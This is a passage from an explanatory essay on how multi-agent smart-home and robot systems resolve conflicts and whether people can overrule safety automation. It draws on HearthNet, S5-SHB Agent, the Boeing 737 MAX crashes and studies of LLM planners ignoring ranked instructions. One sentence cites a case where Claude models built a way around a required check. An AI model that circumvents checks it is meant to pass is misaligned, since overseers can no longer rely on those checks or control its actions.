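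Agents send regular signals, called heartbeats, to show they are running. If an agent misses them for two intervals in a row (60 seconds by default), the root agent marks it as unresponsive and checks which of its tasks are recorded as finished. It gives an unfinished task to another agent only if that agent can do it and gets a new lease. Otherwise the task is retried after increasingly long pauses or goes to a person. The old agent may have carried out the command just before it crashed, so the command must be safe to repeat. "Set the fan to 50%" meets this requirement, but repeating "make the fan 10 points faster" would increase the speed twice.

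HearthNet has shared causes of failure too. The root agent and the program that passes messages between agents run on the same small computer. If that computer stops, the system can't issue or deliver leases. All agents also depend on language models accessed over the internet. The paper describes the librarian as a pure observer, but the project page says it also validates leases and detects conflicts. In either case, the other agents read the home's state from the librarian's repository, so they can't confirm that a command is current without the librarian.

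The design assumes that agents may crash but are honest. Zhan and colleagues don't cover agents controlled by an attacker or attackers who resend recorded messages. Honest agents can also cause trouble, as in a failure in *AgentAbstain* where Claude models built a way around a required check. A lease protects a device only if every command to it must go through the adapter, so the agents shouldn't have the device's password.

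### What five successes can show

Five successes in five trials are weak evidence of reliability. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, it passes five independent trials with probability *p*⁵. Setting *p*⁵ = 0.05 gives *p* = 0.55, so the result supports only a success rate above about 55% at 95% confidence. For requests involving several devices, four successes in five trials support a rate above about 34%.

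For *n* trials without an error, the highest error rate that remains plausible is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Trials without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 cases without an error, or about 4,700 if one error occurs. A house with one conflict a day would need more than eight years to produce 3,000 cases. The cases also have to resemble the conflicts the system will have to resolve later, because repeating one scene 3,000 times would mostly show that the system handles that scene.

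Ruling out rare dangers takes far more evidence. Cruise said the October 2023 crash was the first in over five million miles in which one of its cars injured a pedestrian. The company estimated that the fault in its collision software could lead to a dangerous collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, five million miles of driving had only a 5% to 39% chance of producing such a collision. Showing by driving alone that the true rate was below that range would take about 300 million miles without such a collision.

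Fallbacks are hard to test in normal use because they seldom run. If only 20 of every 1,000 conflicts reach the second layer, collecting 3,000 cases for it takes 150,000 conflicts. Testers can collect them much faster by deliberately causing failures, such as cutting off the arbiter, garbling its replies or freezing a sensor. *When Errors Become Narratives* recommends such tests to prove that a safeguard works. But these tests cover only failures that somebody has thought of, and Koopman notes that Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the pedestrian.

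## Whether people can overrule the safety layer

Residents of a house run by S5-SHB Agent can change 18 settings, but not the nine that Rangila and colleagues have locked. The open settings range from room temperature and quiet hours to the two priority sliders and the monthly budget for LLM calls. The locked ones are

- the Safety agent's priority of 1.0
- its unconditional override
- the smoke threshold of 0.3
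- the gas threshold of 50 parts per million
- the minimum number of active detectors
- the minimum class of language model for safety work
- the management of signing keys
- the validation of blockchain entries
- the logging of changes to settings.

The software refuses to change any of these "regardless of requester identity", and it has no procedure for exceptions.

Sajid, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in 6G Networks*, propose nearly the opposite order for robots that share a wireless network:

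1. commands from people, and emergency stops
2. certified collision avoidance
3. coordinated tasks
4. efficiency and comfort.

If the robots can't agree before a deadline, each one enters a preset low-risk condition, such as braking or hovering. A learned policy may rank the possible actions but can't override the certified safety monitor.

It's less clear whether a person can overrule the safety layer. The monitor on each robot may reject any remote proposal, and a command that a person sends over the network could count as one. If it does, people don't really rank first. The paper's simulation tests how robots share network capacity and computing power, so it provides no evidence about the ranking.

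### The case for each order

The best argument for locking the safety settings is that people make worse decisions in an emergency than they do beforehand. A frightened resident may lock the door against an imagined burglar during a fire. Locking the settings also means the system doesn't have to identify who is giving a command to change them. In the example house, the NLU agent turns speech into commands, so giving people top priority would in practice give that agent top priority, even when it misinterprets a resident or picks up speech from a visitor or the television.

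But locked settings don't stop an impostor from unlocking the door by voice. Under the fixed ranking, a spoken "unlock" has the NLU agent's priority of 0.85, which is higher than the Security agent's 0.8. Moving the security slider above 0.625 reverses this order, but Security then also outranks the real resident's spoken commands.

The best argument for ranking people first is that automation can be wrong in ways only somebody on the spot can see. A person in the kitchen can tell toast from a burning curtain when a smoke sensor can't. If a sensor sticks at a high reading, the system will repeat the same mistake until somebody intervenes. A complete lock prevents that intervention, and even prevents cautious changes such as lowering the smoke threshold to 0.2 for a resident who needs more time to get out.

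Residents may also be able to get around the lock. They can set the budget for LLM calls anywhere from 0 to 1,000, and Rangila and colleagues don't explain what happens to the Safety agent when the budget runs out. If its calls stop, a resident can disable the agent by setting a low budget, without changing a locked setting, although the Emergency Scanner would keep working.

### Stopping a device and making it act

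Separating the right to stop a device from the right to make it act resolves much of this dispute. Suppose a warehouse lets anyone stop its cart, as the rules for emergency stops already require for many machines, but lets no one override the cart's collision check. An impostor can then delay a delivery but can't cause a crash, and someone who presses the button in a panic does little harm.

| Person's command | Safety layer's command | Result with separate rights |
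|---|---|---|
| Stop | None, because the way is clear | The cart stops |
| Go | Stop | The cart stays where it is |
| Stop | Move out of a forklift's path | Still disputed |
| Move left | Move right | Still disputed |

Keeping the cart stopped can also be dangerous. If a dirty sensor detects an obstacle that isn't there, the cart might block a fire exit. The designer could let someone standing beside the cart move it very slowly while holding down a button. This gives the person some power to override the stop but limits the damage if they are wrong.

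Separate rights help much less when stopping is unsafe or has no clear meaning. An airliner can't stop in the air, and the front door has no neutral position, so "stop unlocking" means "stay locked". People may then need a right to stop the automation while the device keeps working. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed even though their pilots had that right.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), explains that this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as close to a stall. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. A false reading of the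 angle could make MCAS overrule the pilots, although Boeing had designed it only to improve handling.

The original version of MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. Pilots could stop or reverse its action with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. But releasing a switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

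The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes three flights on which the left sensor gave a false reading.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | Crew's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight of the same aircraft | About 20° higher | Countered several inputs, then used the cutout switches | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° higher | Countered more than 20 inputs in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, 189 dead |
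| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Up to 59° higher | Countered two inputs and used the cutout switches, which were later back on | Crashed, 157 dead |

The cutout switches disconnect the stabiliser's motor. On the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain used them, switched the motor back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and disconnected the motor again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand until they landed. The next crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault, but kept countering the inputs with the electric switches. The FAA quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the force on the control column reached 103 pounds and the crew could no longer hold their altitude.

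The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches, but these disconnected the pilots' own electric trim along with MCAS. The stabiliser stayed in a nose-down position, so the pilots had to keep pulling back on the control column. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two short nose-up commands from the electric trim, which suggests that somebody had switched the motor back on, probably to regain powered trim. Five seconds after those commands, MCAS pushed the nose down for the last time.

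MCAS moved the stabiliser by a set amount from its current position, so its commands could add up. If each command moves the stabiliser 2.5° and the pilots bring it back 2.2° each time, after ten rounds it is 3° out of position, more than a full MCAS command. AirInsight reproduces a finding by the Indonesian investigators that such an accumulated error could become too large to counter with the control column alone.

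Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted stabiliser movement. Its simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the other effects of a false sensor reading. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing and the regulator had expected.

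Investigators disagree about how much the Ethiopian crew could have done to recover the aircraft. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) attributes the crash to repeated nose-down commands resulting from a false sensor reading, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the NTSB held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures of the time. The NTSB also concluded that the sensor had lost its vane, most likely because a bird struck it. The two positions are compatible, because the crew might have been able to recover even though the software made the fault much harder to handle.

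Both sides of the argument over whether people should be able to overrule the automation can cite this case. The automation was wrong and the pilots were right to pull the nose up, so a system that refused all their commands would have been worse. But the pilots could overrule it only by finding the right switches amid several alarms, and only one of three crews used them successfully.

### An override that comes back

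An automatic override that returns a few seconds after a person counters it puts the burden on that person. MCAS could repeat its command indefinitely, and the pilots had to counter it fully every time while flying the aircraft and looking for the right checklist.

Boeing's redesign, as the FAA describes it, changes this in three ways.

- MCAS compares both sensors and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they disagree too much.
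- It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and using the trim switches no longer resets it. The angle has to fall below the threshold before MCAS can act again.
- It can't move the stabiliser so far that pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch with the column alone.

Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* argues that both accidents would have been prevented if the plane's automatic system had commanded the nose down only once, because pilots could have managed a single command.

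The Emergency Scanner has a similar weakness. If a resident locks the door while the smoke reading is still above 0.3, the scanner would presumably unlock it at its next reading, at most 10 seconds later, and would do so each time the resident locked it until the smoke cleared.

Copying the MCAS rule exactly would be dangerous, though. In a real fire, the smoke may never fall below the threshold, so one mistaken command from a resident would disable the scanner's response for the whole fire. MCAS could act just once because one stabiliser movement was enough for its purpose. The scanner must be able to act again on new evidence, such as heat, smoke in a second room or a much higher reading, but not just because 10 seconds have passed.

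### Ranking instructions to a language model

People can also overrule automation by instructing the language model that plans its actions. Such instructions can be ambiguous, and they may lose influence as more text follows them. *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the supervisor submit each instruction with fixed fields, such as the robot and the type of restriction. A program rejects incomplete entries, stores the valid ones and puts them at the start of every later prompt. The planning model can read the instructions but can't add, change or delete any.

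| Rank | Type | Example | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constraint | Robot 2's battery is critical, so give it no more jobs | When the supervisor lifts it |
| 2 | Priority | Job 6 is a cardiac arrest, so treat it as more urgent | When the job is done |
| 3 | Strategy | Keep the robots in separate areas | After a set number of planning cycles, or with the mission |

A new instruction replaces an older one of the same type about the same robot or job. The automatic expiry helps because busy supervisors may forget to cancel an instruction. Constraints can still linger, like the forgotten overrides in building controls, although the paper's algorithm also removes them when their job is complete.

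The researchers tested nine language models in eight simulated scenarios. Each model had five runs with the instructions and five without. The table shows the average task completion rate across the models.

| Scenario | Instruction | Without | With | Models better | Models worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent job far away | Priority | 92% | 94% | 1 | 0 |
| Robots must spread out | Strategy | 89% | 94% | 1 | 1 |
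| Urgent job and spreading out | Priority and strategy | 91% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| New job appears late | Priority | 83% | 78% | 6 | 2 |
| Job in a sealed room | Constraint | 42% | 72% | 4 | 0 |
| Robots with different abilities | Constraint | 92% | 92% | 1 | 3 |
| Narrow corridor | Strategy | 79% | 66% | 2 | 4 |
| Jobs that need several robots | Strategy | 78% | 78% | 2 | 3 |

Results improved in 18 of 71 comparisons, got worse in 13 and stayed the same in 40. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B went from 0% to 100% in two scenarios, while ASI1 fell from 100% to 0% on the jobs that need several robots. The narrow-corridor row leaves out DeepSeek-R1, which reached its output limit before it had assigned any jobs. That would be a failure in practice, so 14 is a fairer count of the results that got worse.

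The instructions also had mixed effects on cost, cutting GPT-4o's average input in the corridor by 38% but nearly tripling Qwen3-32B's. Tran and colleagues conclude that a model's size doesn't predict whether the instructions will help it, and recommend testing each model before use.

The comparison can't show that the format works better than ordinary text, because the models in the other condition received no instruction at all. In the sealed-room scenario, the gain may come just from telling the model not to assign the task. The test also counted completed tasks without measuring whether the models followed instructions, so a model that followed a limit on how many robots could enter the corridor might finish fewer tasks than one that ignored it.

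### Why ranking instructions doesn't enforce them

Tran and colleagues' program only sorts the instructions before it builds the prompt. If a constraint conflicts with a priority, both remain in the prompt, and the language model still writes the plan. Tran and colleagues nevertheless say that a fixed rule resolves conflicts between instructions without the language model.

Suppose Robot 2 has a critical battery and is the only robot close to the patient with a cardiac arrest. The battery constraint ranks higher, so the model should leave Robot 2 out. It may still send the robot, either because it misses the constraint or because it gives more weight to saving the patient, and no later step checks the plan. The experiment didn't test such a conflict, because the only scenario that combined two types of instruction allowed both to be satisfied.

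Some of the models that Laddha and colleagues tested often ignored priority numbers, which is a reason to expect models to disobey instructions. Protecting the instructions from tampering doesn't prevent this, because a model can ignore an instruction without deleting it.

Ordinary code could enforce the constraint by rejecting any plan that gives Robot 2 a job, much as Hewitt's gatekeeper rejects settings that a device doesn't have. The same approach protects the locked settings in S5-SHB Agent, which stay the same whatever a language model outputs. This approach is harder to apply to an instruction such as "maximise coverage", because somebody first has to define how much coverage is enough. The code would also enforce a bad constraint, so if Robot 2 had just enough charge to reach the patient, the supervisor would need to lift it quickly.

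### A resident who says the smoke is from cooking

Suppose burnt toast raises the smoke reading to 0.35 at 19:00, and the Emergency Scanner unlocks the front door. At 19:01, a resident in the kitchen tells the system that the smoke is from cooking and asks it to lock the door again.

When the safety settings are locked, an "unlock" command from the Safety agent overrides a "lock" command from the NLU agent in the same cycle. If the Safety agent sends nothing because the door is already unlocked, the NLU agent's command locks it, but presumably only until the scanner's next reading. The resident can't raise the smoke threshold to keep the door locked.

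If a resident's command to lock the door takes priority over the safety layer, the door locks and stays locked. That is the right result if the smoke is only from burnt toast. But if there is a fire behind the cooker that the resident hasn't noticed, the door stays locked until somebody changes the command, and by then the resident may be unable to.

A time-limited override could let the resident keep the door locked for five minutes, under these conditions:

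- The resident has to press a button inside the house, so a voice from the street or the television isn't enough.
- The override applies only to the front door, and the smoke alarm keeps sounding.
- It ends immediately if the temperature rises fast or a sensor in another room detects smoke.
- The system gives a warning before the time runs out, and extending it takes another press.

| Rule | Toast, smoke clears at 19:04 | Fire, temperature rises fast from 19:02 |
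|---|---|---|
| Safety settings locked | Mostly unlocked until 19:04 | Unlocked |
| People first | Locked from 19:01 | Locked until somebody changes the command |
| Five-minute override | Locked from 19:01 | Locked at 19:01, unlocked at 19:02 |

Whether the override is worthwhile depends on how often residents are wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the smoke comes from a dangerous fire after all, and *m* the share of such fires that the other sensors miss. *H* is the harm of a locked door in a fire, and *B* the harm of leaving the door unlocked for five minutes. The override does more good than harm if

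*qmH* < (1 − *q*)*B*.

If *H* is 10,000 times *B* and there are no other sensors, *m* is 1 and residents may be wrong at most once in 10,000 times. If other sensors catch nine in ten of these fires, *m* is 0.1 and the limit rises to about once in 1,000, which is still demanding. An unlocked door does little harm in five minutes with somebody awake in the kitchen, so the locked settings are probably the better choice here, and certainly better than letting the resident override them indefinitely. A handle that always opens the door from the inside would make *H* much smaller and the override easier to justify.

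The answer changes if the sensor sticks at 0.35, because the locked settings would then leave the door unlocked all night and no command from a resident could keep it locked. A five-minute override would be little better. The resident would have to press the button 96 times in eight hours, repeatedly countering the same false reading as the Lion Air crew did. After perhaps three presses with no other sign of fire, the system should treat the sensor as faulty, request a repair and rely on the remaining sensors. This works only if another sensor in the house can detect a fire.
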